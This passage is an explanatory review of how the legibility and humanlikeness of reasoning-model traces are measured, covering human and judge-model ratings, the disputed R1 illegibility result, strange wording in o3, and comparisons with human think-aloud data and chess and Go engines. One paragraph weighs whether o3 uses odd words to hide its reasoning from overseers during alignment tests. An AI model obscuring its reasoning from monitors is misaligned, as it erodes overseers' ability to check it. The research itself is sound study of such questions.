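| Saw why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Found no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People found R1's traces the hardest to follow, although the ratings were still slightly above the middle of the scale. The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably averages, since the median of whole-number ratings from 25 people would be a whole number.

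The ratings for gaps show a weakness of this method. A summary of a trace normally contains fewer steps than the trace, yet people were more likely to say that the summaries had no major gaps. They seem to have rated how smoothly the text read rather than how complete the argument was.

Readers also varied considerably. A shorter paper on the same study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), compares R1's traces with the two-step traces using the Mann-Whitney *U* test. For the question about why the model reached its conclusion, *U* was 161. Dividing by the number of possible pairs of participants gives

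161 / (25 × 25) ≈ 0.26

If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read R1's traces would therefore have given the higher rating about 26% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference between the groups is clear, but a single reader's rating is weak evidence about a trace. The 26% figure reflects both differences of opinion between readers and differences between the types of trace. To measure agreement directly, researchers would compare different people's ratings of the same traces.

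The task also favoured short traces. Participants only had to find one or two facts in a list, so most of a long trace was unnecessary reading. On a difficult mathematics problem, a two-sentence trace would probably leave readers confused, and R1's longer one might help them.

Despite their low ratings, R1's traces were the best training material for three of the four models that Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned. Training on the two-step traces, which people found easiest to follow, led to lower accuracy than training on R1's traces, the summaries or the explanations. The best traces for training a model can therefore be quite different from the ones people understand most easily.

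### Ratings by other models

Having people read thousands of long traces is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another model to rate them. This judge model receives a trace and a description of the scale, and returns a score with a short explanation.

A judge's score depends on what kind of reader it assumes. In one test, GPT-4o gave a chemistry trace a middling score partly because its notation might confuse people who couldn't read chemical structures. A chemist would probably have found the trace clear. Judges may also penalise Chinese words that make sense in context, or confuse hard-to-follow text with meaningless text.

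If researchers use the same judge for two checkpoints, a tendency to score every trace too harshly won't affect the difference between the checkpoints' scores. But if the judge gives lower scores to traces with technical terms, legibility could appear to fall when the later checkpoint had only learned more chemistry. Researchers can check for this by having people rate a sample of traces from each checkpoint and seeing whether the judge's scores match the human ratings equally well for both.

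### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early case of a model whose traces became hard to read during reinforcement learning. It mixed English and Chinese, much as if someone solving a counting problem in English wrote one step in Chinese. A reader who knows both languages could follow every step, and bilingual people also switch languages. The mixing therefore made the traces less readable for most people, but it isn't good evidence that the model used an unfamiliar procedure.

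DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on readable examples and also rewarded it for keeping to one language. The reward was the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. For example, if the question was in English and 360 of the 400 words in the trace were English, the reward would be 0.9.

The language reward measures only which language the words belong to. A string of unrelated English words would get the full reward, while a clear argument with a few Chinese words would get slightly less. The accuracy reward would usually discourage nonsense, but neither reward directly favours steps a reader can check.

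DeepSeek-AI's changes also make R1 a poor test of what reinforcement learning does by itself. If R1's traces are readable, that may be because its developers trained it to write readable traces.

### The disputed R1 result

Arun Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that reinforcement learning often makes traces illegible. He had R1 attempt 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, with the answer choices removed to make them harder. GPT-4o then scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30, and some of its traces turned into strings of unrelated words and fragments.

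A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist doubted this result, because the R1 traces he had seen were fluent. Jose had used R1 through a service that passes requests to companies that host open models, and a company can easily set up R1 incorrectly. The model then lapses into what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", sometimes in its final answers as well as its traces.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different hosting company. The table compares the new results with Jose's original data.

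| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or above | 79% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or above | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Jose's paper had put the share of traces scoring 7 or above at 29.4%, but nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce that figure from the original data.

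The new host's answers suggest that it wasn't running a weaker version of the model, which could have explained its more legible traces. Correct answers rose by an amount small enough to be chance, but wrong answers fell by much more. The difference was greatest on the questions where the original traces had been worst, with an average score of 7 or above. On these, the original host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the new host's 48%. Both companies seem to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference.

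R1 did worse on these questions than on the rest even with the new host, so the gibberish had appeared mainly on hard questions. R1 probably writes longer traces on those, which would give a faulty setup more chances to fail. A researcher who didn't know about the fault could easily have concluded that R1 switches to a private language on hard questions.

Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said that the judge had given high illegibility scores to some traces that were still legible.

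Some of his other findings may still hold. Jose thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. He also generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. The more legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. He takes this as a sign that models can still make some use of illegible text. The claim that reinforcement learning can make traces harder to read doesn't depend on his study, since DeepSeek-AI reported it for R1-Zero, but it is now much less clear how often this happens.

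### Whether weaker models can use a trace

Legibility can also be measured by what a reader can do with a trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used weaker models as the readers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. They gave a small model the first part of a trace, let it continue from there, and checked its answer. They repeated this with longer and longer parts to see how much each stretch of the trace helped.

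Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over all these lengths. Suppose a small model is right 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the time after reading a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of one model's traces. Those traces score 67.5%. If another model's traces lead to accuracies of 20%, 20%, 30% and 90%, they score 40%, because most of the useful information comes at the end.

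A trace that states the answer in its first line would also get a high score, so Roytburg and colleagues added a measure of how evenly the useful information is spread. They recorded the point in each trace at which the small model first answered correctly. If *h*(*x*) is the share of traces for which this happened at point *x*, and there are *n* possible points, the second-order transfer utility is

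−Σ *h*(*x*) ln *h*(*x*) / ln *n*

This is 1 if the first correct answer is equally likely to come at every point, and 0 if it always comes at the same point.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank on first-order transfer utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

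Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to write traces that are less useful to weaker ones, and report a correlation of −0.39. The evidence is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models, yet their traces ranked first and third for usefulness. Correlating the overall ranks of all 12 models gives only about −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models.

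The measure seems fairly sound. Longer traces tended to score higher, but the ranking stayed similar when the researchers controlled for length and when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. Two different small models produced nearly the same ranking.

The scores also partly predicted whether a weak model could tell correct traces from incorrect ones. In mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues had a larger model insert errors into traces and asked a small model to flag the faulty ones. The share of flagged traces that were faulty correlated at 0.90 with the transfer utility of the model that wrote them, and at 0.84 after controlling for length. In science, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after controlling for length. A small model that can check a line of algebra may not know enough chemistry to check a claim about it.

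The study had no human readers, so it is unclear how much of this applies to people. R1's traces ranked third of 12 for weaker models, while the participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found them tiring. These results don't conflict, because the participants compared R1's traces with shorter texts, not with other models' traces. But thousands of repetitive words don't tire or frustrate a small model, so transfer utility could easily favour traces that people wouldn't finish reading.

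### Why the wording becomes strange

Some models' reasoning traces contain strange wording that hosting faults can't explain. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, used words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "disclaim" in ways that barely resemble English, sometimes many times in a row. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) describes several possible causes and what we would expect to see if each were correct.

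The strange words may help the model reason. A model could gradually give ordinary words new meanings until it has a compact private vocabulary. If so, removing the words should greatly reduce its accuracy. 1a3orn also expects their frequencies to follow the pattern found in human languages, where the tenth most common word appears roughly a tenth as often as the most common one. That test is weak because random typing produces a similar pattern.

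Nonsense could also be useful without meaning anything. A model that keeps repeating a failed approach can't take a break as a person can, but filler text would push the failed attempts further back in its context and might make a new approach more likely. In one trace, o3 repeated a few words over and over, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the task. If this is why models write nonsense, the nonsense should come in large blocks.

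Jose favours the view that strange wording is a by-product of training. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more likely, including an accidental repetition that came just after a good idea. The repetition can then become a habit even though it doesn't help, so removing it should do little or no harm. Meta's report on one of its coding models, quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post, fits this account. Gibberish usually lowered the model's reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

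The wording may also drift, as a language does on an isolated island, because nothing rewards the model for writing as people do. If so, making the model write normally shouldn't reduce its performance. 1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation, because penalising non-human language seems to reduce performance somewhat. But an added penalty can pull training away from accuracy whatever caused the strange wording, so the reduction doesn't rule out drift as the whole explanation.

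In o3's traces, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent as in ordinary text when the model worked on science questions, and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of its alignment. This is evidence against the suspicion that models use strange words to hide their reasoning from human readers. If they did, the words should be more common in alignment tests, where the model has reason to think that someone is checking its behaviour.

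Jose points out that deleting the strange words to see whether accuracy falls would give a result that is hard to interpret. The edited trace would no longer look like anything the model normally writes, and this alone could lower its accuracy. The explanations can also all be true at different times. For example, a word might enter the traces by accident and later become useful.

The training stage responsible for o3's strange text is uncertain too. Researchers who have seen o3's traces from before its safety training report that the extreme repetition was mostly absent, although some words had already changed meaning. If they are right, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks wasn't the main cause of o3's strangest text.

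Strange wording still appears in recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5's reasoning is somewhat denser, heavier in jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. During reinforcement learning, its traces became illegible when it worked for a long time on a few kinds of task. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage from the system card that describes invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The model usually returned to normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

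The example in that passage, from a card game, is a dense string of card symbols, arrows, abbreviations for columns, and skulls that seem to mark dead ends. Most people couldn't read it, but it looks more like notes a person might scribble while working through the same game than like token soup. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* suggests that it is compression rather than a new language. Researchers could test this by giving the trace to experienced players who know the rules and the position of the cards. If the players could work out which moves the model was considering, the trace would be shorthand. They could then judge whether they would have considered the same moves.

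## Classifying the strategies that models and people use

A reader may be able to follow a model's reasoning without knowing whether a person would have solved the problem that way. Psychologists have long studied people's methods by asking them to think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind as they work. Researchers transcribe the recording, divide it into steps, and assign each step to a category such as calculating, checking or working backwards from the goal. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used such transcripts to develop early computer models of human problem solving, and Anders Ericsson and Simon later set out the method in detail.

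A model's reasoning trace is already written down, so researchers can code it with the same categories they use for people. They give people and the model the same problems, then compare how often each category appears.

### Coding what people say

Coding takes so long that classic studies often had only a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to code the speech of people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 2, 3, 4 and 12, a player might say, "Twelve times two is 24, so I need a one. Four minus three is one." They turned each attempt into a graph whose points are the sets of numbers still available and whose links are the operations the player tried. They also recorded subgoals, such as making a one. Of the 640 people who thought aloud, 541 produced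 usable recordings, and these participants set subgoals in only 9% of their attempts.

Labeling strategies takes judgment, so at least two coders should independently label some of the same material. Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 steps, and each labels 70% of the steps as calculation, 20% as checking and 10% as backtracking. They would agree on 54% of the steps by chance (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so Cohen's kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

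Wurgaft and colleagues needed a different measure for graphs, so they counted the changes that would turn one coder's graph into the other's and divided by the larger number of points plus the larger number of links. If one graph has five points and four links, and the other is the same except for one extra point and one extra link, the distance is 2 / (6 + 5), or about 0.18.

Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts and agreed with each other more than any of seven language models agreed with them, although the best models came fairly close. Each researcher took about eight hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, coded all 4,947 attempts in under two hours.

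A study that compares people with models should check the coder's accuracy on text from each. A coder that misses more steps in hesitant speech than in tidy writing would make people seem to use fewer strategies than they do.

### The distance between two strategy profiles

Once researchers have labelled each solution by its main strategy, they can describe a group by the share of solutions that use each one. In this invented example, people mostly work backwards and the model mostly tries cases:

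| Strategy | People | Model | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from the goal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trying cases one by one | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A simple distance between the two profiles is half the sum of the absolute differences:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| = ½ (0.4 + 0.0 + 0.4) = 0.4

The distance is 0 if the model and people use the strategies in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no strategy in common. Here, 40% of the model's solutions would have to use a different strategy for its proportions to match people's.

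Random variation inflates this distance, because the distance can never be negative. Two groups with the same underlying shares as the people in the table would still be about 0.11 apart on average if each contributed 50 solutions. Researchers should therefore compare the model's distance from people with the distance between two random groups of people.

The distance also doesn't reflect any strategy that the coding scheme leaves out. Suppose the model solves half the problems by a method no person uses, and solves the rest with people's three strategies in the same proportions as people do. If the scheme comes from human transcripts and the coders discard whatever doesn't fit, the remaining solutions have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the distance is 0. Counting the fourth strategy would raise it to 0.5. A scheme for detecting drift therefore needs a category for solutions that fit no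 other category, and researchers should examine those solutions closely.

### Cognitive elements in speech and traces

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind. They drew on earlier psychology research to list 28 "cognitive elements", including operations such as backtracking, ways of organising information, and awareness of one's own limits. They analysed 192,212 model traces in total. For the direct comparison with people, 236 participants thought aloud on 30 problems, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 reasoning models each solved the same problems once.

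GPT-4.1 scored every element in every transcript and trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Longer texts contain more elements, so Li and colleagues multiplied each score by log 368 / log *w*, where *w* is the text's word count and 368 is the median. A score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace becomes 1.71.

| Average score | People, all answers | Models, all answers | People, correct answers | Models, correct answers |
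|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Verification of steps | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Awareness of own knowledge and ability | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Awareness of circumstances and other people | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models use nearly all the elements people use, but differ in how they monitor and direct their reasoning. Part of the difference seems to come from accuracy, since people were right in only 38% of their attempts and the models were right much more often. Among correct answers, the gap in logical coherence shrinks from 0.58 to 0.13, and models score slightly higher than people on awareness of their own knowledge and ability. This comparison may not fully correct for accuracy,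 because the problems that people solved may have been the easier ones.

People and models differed most clearly when the problems became more open-ended. The verification score fell by 0.16 in people and 0.76 in models between mathematical story problems and case analyses, which have no single right answer. The score for judging overall progress fell by 0.08 in people and 0.72 in models. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check their work through training on problems with checkable answers, so they check less when there is no answer to recompute. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't test it because it includes no base models. At least six of the 15 models also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces.

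The coding has two weaknesses. Two people scored a set of pilot transcripts and then reviewed GPT-4.1's labels while the team revised the model's instructions, but approving labels is easier than producing the same ones independently. Some categories are also so broad that a person and a model can get the same score for doing quite different things. For example, *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which describes another coding scheme, points out that Li and colleagues use the widest possible definition of restructuring a problem.

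### The order of the steps

A profile of strategy shares also doesn't show the order in which the strategies occur. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, used GPT-4o to divide 400 of DeepSeek-R1's traces into stages and checked its labels by hand. R1 typically restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer, then repeatedly reconsiders that answer before settling on a final one.

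Marjanović and colleagues compared R1's reasoning pattern with the stages of human problem solving described in earlier research. People may start with a quick guess, make a plan before carrying it out, and monitor their progress. R1 rarely guesses first, and it plans as it goes. It also returns repeatedly to ideas it has already examined, which they call rumination. When asked how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together, R1 soon found the correct answer, 720. It then doubted itself at least 20 times, also arriving at 240 and 480 along the way.

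This comparison used descriptions of how people generally reason, so it can't show how often people ruminate on the same problems. Another part of the study used human data on sentences such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", which readers tend to misread at first. R1 wrote more about the sentences that people more often misunderstood, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between trace length and human accuracy. But its method looked quite unlike a person's, because it also wrote long, repetitive traces about easy versions of the sentences, debating grammatical points that English speakers settle without thinking about grammar.

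These patterns may not come from reinforcement learning, because R1 also learned from curated examples of reasoning. Not all reasoning models show them. Qwen3 reasoned much like R1 on mathematics, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS followed a very different pattern.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tracked models' strategies during reinforcement learning. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

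Both models began with similarly low accuracy. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often than Llama before training, and its accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more common.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours caused the improvement by fine-tuning Llama on examples of them before the same reinforcement learning. This version of Llama did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, but examples padded with meaningless text didn't help. Training Llama on mathematical texts rich in the four behaviours also worked. These results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours a model already has.

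Reinforcement learning also changed the mix of strategies. After Llama had learned all four behaviours from the examples, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards. Gandhi and colleagues had no human data, so we can't tell whether this made the model less humanlike. Wurgaft and colleagues found that people seldom set subgoals in the Game of 24, so the weaker subgoal setting might have made the model more humanlike. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problems to people and to the model before and after reinforcement learning. They would also need a single coding scheme, because the two studies define subgoals differently.

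Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing out its checks. Earlier it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but now it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as the checking having become implicit. A coder who looks for explicit checks would record less verification, although the model may have changed only what it wrote down.

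### Inferring strategies from choices

Researchers can avoid this problem by inferring the strategy from choices alone. They write a mathematical model of how a solver might make decisions, with a few adjustable numbers called parameters. They then fit the decision model separately to each person's and each language model's choices, usually by finding the parameter values that make those choices most probable. If people and a language model have similar values, they behave alike in the respects the parameters describe.

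*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players press buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, then say which one favours red. Forty-six people completed 100 games each, and a wide range of language models played at least 1,400 games each.

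Guiomar and colleagues assumed that players keep a running total of the evidence for each button. If *h*ₜ is the total after round *t* and Δ*h*ₜ is the evidence from that round, then

*h*ₜ = (1 − β)*h*ₜ₋₁ + Δ*h*ₜ

A player with β = 0 has perfect memory. A positive β means older evidence fades, and a negative β means early evidence counts too much. A second parameter, κ, determines how strongly the totals influence choices. Suppose a player with perfect memory and no preference for particular buttons has seen one button show red three times and has no evidence about the others. The player picks that button 32% of the time if κ is 0.2, 66% if κ is 1, and almost always if κ is 5. Guiomar and colleagues fitted κ separately for pressing buttons and for the final answer. Two more parameters cover preferences for particular buttons and attempts to press unavailable ones.

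People named the right button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best language model in the comparison. When Guiomar and colleagues let models reason for longer, most of them remembered evidence more accurately and used it more consistently in their final answers, which brought their parameters closer to those of skilled people. But the models didn't become much better at gathering evidence, and the evidence they had still influenced which button they pressed much less than it did for people.

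The difference between models and people in how they gather evidence is more informative than their growing similarity in how they interpret it. An ideal player would also have perfect memory and use evidence consistently, so almost any solver that got better at the final answer would move in that direction. The comparison varied how much the models reasoned, not how developers had trained them, so it doesn't conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's responses.

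A fitted model can miss strategies too. If a language model used a method that the equations don't describe, the fitting procedure would still return values for β and κ. Guiomar and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating players with the fitted values, and the simulations reproduced the main features of how people and models played. The equations therefore summarise the behaviour well, but a different process could produce the same choices.

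The approach suits comparisons of checkpoints because it works for base models, which may not write usable traces. Its main limitation is that the task must be simple enough to describe in a few equations. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* applied a simpler version to a game of combining elements, using a regression to estimate how strongly uncertainty drives each player's choices.

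### Whether a report shows the strategy used

The main objection to coding traces is that a model may not have used the strategy it describes, as in the experiments with deliberately wrong traces. Li and colleagues' results suggest that failure is also harder to detect in traces than in speech. People's logical coherence averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, while the models' scores differed by only 0.17. Another reason to doubt traces is that R1 often re-examined a conclusion just after saying it was sure of it.

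Psychologists have had similar doubts about thinking aloud, including that speaking might change how people think. A 1989 study found some evidence of this, but according to Wurgaft and colleagues, a later meta-analysis of 94 studies found none. In their own experiment, people who worked in silence solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for those who thought aloud, a difference that could be chance. The silent group was also about seven seconds faster on average. But the same problems were hard for both groups. The correlation between the groups' accuracy on each problem was 0.79, close to the 0.83 between random halves of the people who thought aloud.

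This suggests that speaking slows people down without much changing how they solve the problems. Their reports may still be incomplete, because people tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found fewer elements in speech than in traces.

The doubts about people and models are similar, but speech mostly accompanies a person's thinking, while a model's trace can directly affect its answer because the model reads the trace as it writes. Researchers can therefore test individual steps by editing them. If a model writes that a candidate answer is correct, they can change "correct" to "wrong" and let it continue. A model that relies on the check should go back to searching. If it gives the same answer anyway, the check probably played little part, and coders shouldn't count it as verification. Researchers would also need to try edits that shouldn't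 matter, in case any edit changes what the model does next.

Researchers can also test a reported strategy against behaviour, as Siegler did when he compared children's reports with their solution times. In the Game of 24, a player who works backwards should do especially well when two of the numbers multiply to 24. If a checkpoint's traces describe working backwards but it does no better on these problems than on others that need equally many operations, the traces probably don't show how it finds its answers.

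## Chess and Go engines trained by self-play

Board games let researchers compare how people and machines solve problems without relying on self-reported reasoning. The website Lichess publishes millions of chess games with the players' ratings, so researchers can compare an engine (a program that plays the game) with people at almost any level. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 75% chance of winning. The best engines play far better than any person, so researchers can also use them to measure how good a move was. Some engines learned from human games and others only by playing against themselves, so researchers can see what difference human examples make.

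### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind trained its first strong Go program, AlphaGo, in much the same order as developers train language models. A neural network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through reinforcement learning on games against itself. Silver (2016) describes the second stage as adjusting the network to win games rather than to predict moves accurately.

AlphaGo Zero skipped the first stage. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it only the rules and started it from random play. Its network takes in the board and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to minimise

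(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ ln *p*ₐ

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the result the network predicted, πₐ is the probability that the search gave to move *a*, and *p*ₐ is the probability that the network gave to it. With a person's move in place of the search's probabilities, the second term would be the negative log-likelihood of human play.

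Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, mostly between amateurs. They tested how often each network's most probable move matched the move a professional had played, and how well each network predicted the winners of professional games.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
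| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. After 40 days, the larger version was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. The prediction scores are weak evidence for this, because a network that had never seen a human game came to predict about half of professionals' moves, only three to five percentage points below a network trained to imitate people. The imitating network learned from amateur games and predicted new amateur games better (60.4%), so the gap might have been larger if it had learned from professionals.

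The scores also come from the networks alone, without search, so they don't show how often the full, superhuman program would have chosen a professional's move. Without search, the larger self-play network had a rating of only 3,055.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go partly in the order that people do. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. It later discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations they hadn't known. But ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go, and AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

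### Human concepts without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess through self-play. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether its network had learned to represent human chess concepts, such as the threat to a king or the mobility of the pieces. For each concept, they fitted a linear function that predicted the concept's value from the network's internal activity. They repeated this for every block of the network at many training checkpoints.

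Many concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's internal activity than from the raw board, so the network had computed something related to them. Many also emerged at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was changing rapidly. At first, its evaluation of a position depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had. King safety and mobility became important only much later. A second training run developed concepts in a very similar way.

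McGrath and colleagues found that the way AlphaZero's preferred openings changed during training differed notably from the way top human players' openings had changed over time. An engine can therefore develop concepts similar to those of human players while developing different habits of play.

This method can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and a concept can be predictable from the network's activity without influencing its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked instead for concepts that people might not have. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from the alternatives. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games and that another network could learn to use.

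They then showed positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions based on the same concepts. In one position, most players would continue an attack near the opposing king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

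The result suggests that some of AlphaZero's unusual moves come from ideas that people hadn't thought of but can understand, though four players are too few to show how easily people in general could learn them. Schut and colleagues suspect that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a position, while AlphaZero combines familiar concepts more freely. A model's play can therefore differ from people's even when people could learn the ideas behind it.

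### Predicting human moves with Maia

Most engines are designed to find the best move, but the Maia models are trained to predict the move a person would make. Their main score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human player made.

The original Maia (2020) used a separate network for each range of ratings. Maia-2 combined them into one network that takes the players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, whose input also includes the previous seven positions. The test used 884,049 positions from fast online games, excluding opening moves and moves made with little time left. Maia-3 correctly predicted the human player's move in 57.1% of positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 55.9% for Allie, the previous best model. GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model,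 reached 53.7%. It may have beaten Maia-2 partly because its input included the earlier moves of each game.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, compared Maia-2 with Maia-3 at different rating levels, using somewhat slower games.

| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% |

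Maia-3's advantage grows from about 3 percentage points among the weakest players to 9 among those rated 2500 to 2800. Monroe and colleagues suggest this is because weaker players choose inconsistently, so even a perfect model might match only about half of their moves. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes more chess knowledge, which leaves more room for a better model to improve.

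The noise ceiling is lower for weaker players. It is hard to measure directly, because most positions after the opening occur only once and researchers can't see what a second player would have done. Maia-3's score is a useful substitute. A checkpoint that matched 50% of moves at every level would be close to Maia-3 for players rated 900 to 1200 but well behind it for players rated 2500 to 2800.

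### When both players find the best move

A strong engine can match many of a strong player's moves simply because both find the best one. Suppose a strong player finds the best move in 70% of positions, an early checkpoint finds it in 60%, and a later one in 95%. Suppose also that the player and the model succeed independently of each other, and that when both miss the best move, they make the same mistake 30% of the time at the early checkpoint and 10% at the later one. Move-matching accuracy is then

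early: 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.30 ≈ 0.46

late: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.67

Move-matching accuracy rises by 21 points, even though the share of the player's mistakes that the model reproduces falls from 12% at the early checkpoint to 0.5% at the later one. Greater playing accuracy tends to lower error consistency, as in the earlier example of two checkpoints, but here it raises move-matching accuracy. A researcher could therefore report that the same change made the model more humanlike or less, depending on the measure.

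One remedy is to calculate the score separately for each rating level. A good model of people should predict different moves for a beginner and a master in the same position, whereas a pure engine would choose the same move for both. Scores by level can also show whether the model's play shifts from novice towards expert across checkpoints.

Another remedy is to look only at positions where people didn't play the best move. Carlson reports results for Matilda, which takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, adds the Stockfish engine's evaluation of each, and learns to adjust the probabilities to predict people better. Among players rated 2800 or above, this raised move-matching accuracy from 60.6% to 63.0%. Matilda's negative log-likelihood was 34.5% better than Maia-3's when the player chose Stockfish's top move, but 3.8% worse when the player chose a different one. The overall improvement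 therefore hid a small loss in predicting how strong players depart from the engine.

Carlson argues that the engine's evaluations help because strong players calculate too. In a smaller comparison of models with and without them, the evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move was a tactical mistake and the player had instead found Stockfish's top move. This is good evidence that experts often reach the same conclusion as an engine's search, but not that they search in the same way, since engines examine far more positions than people do.

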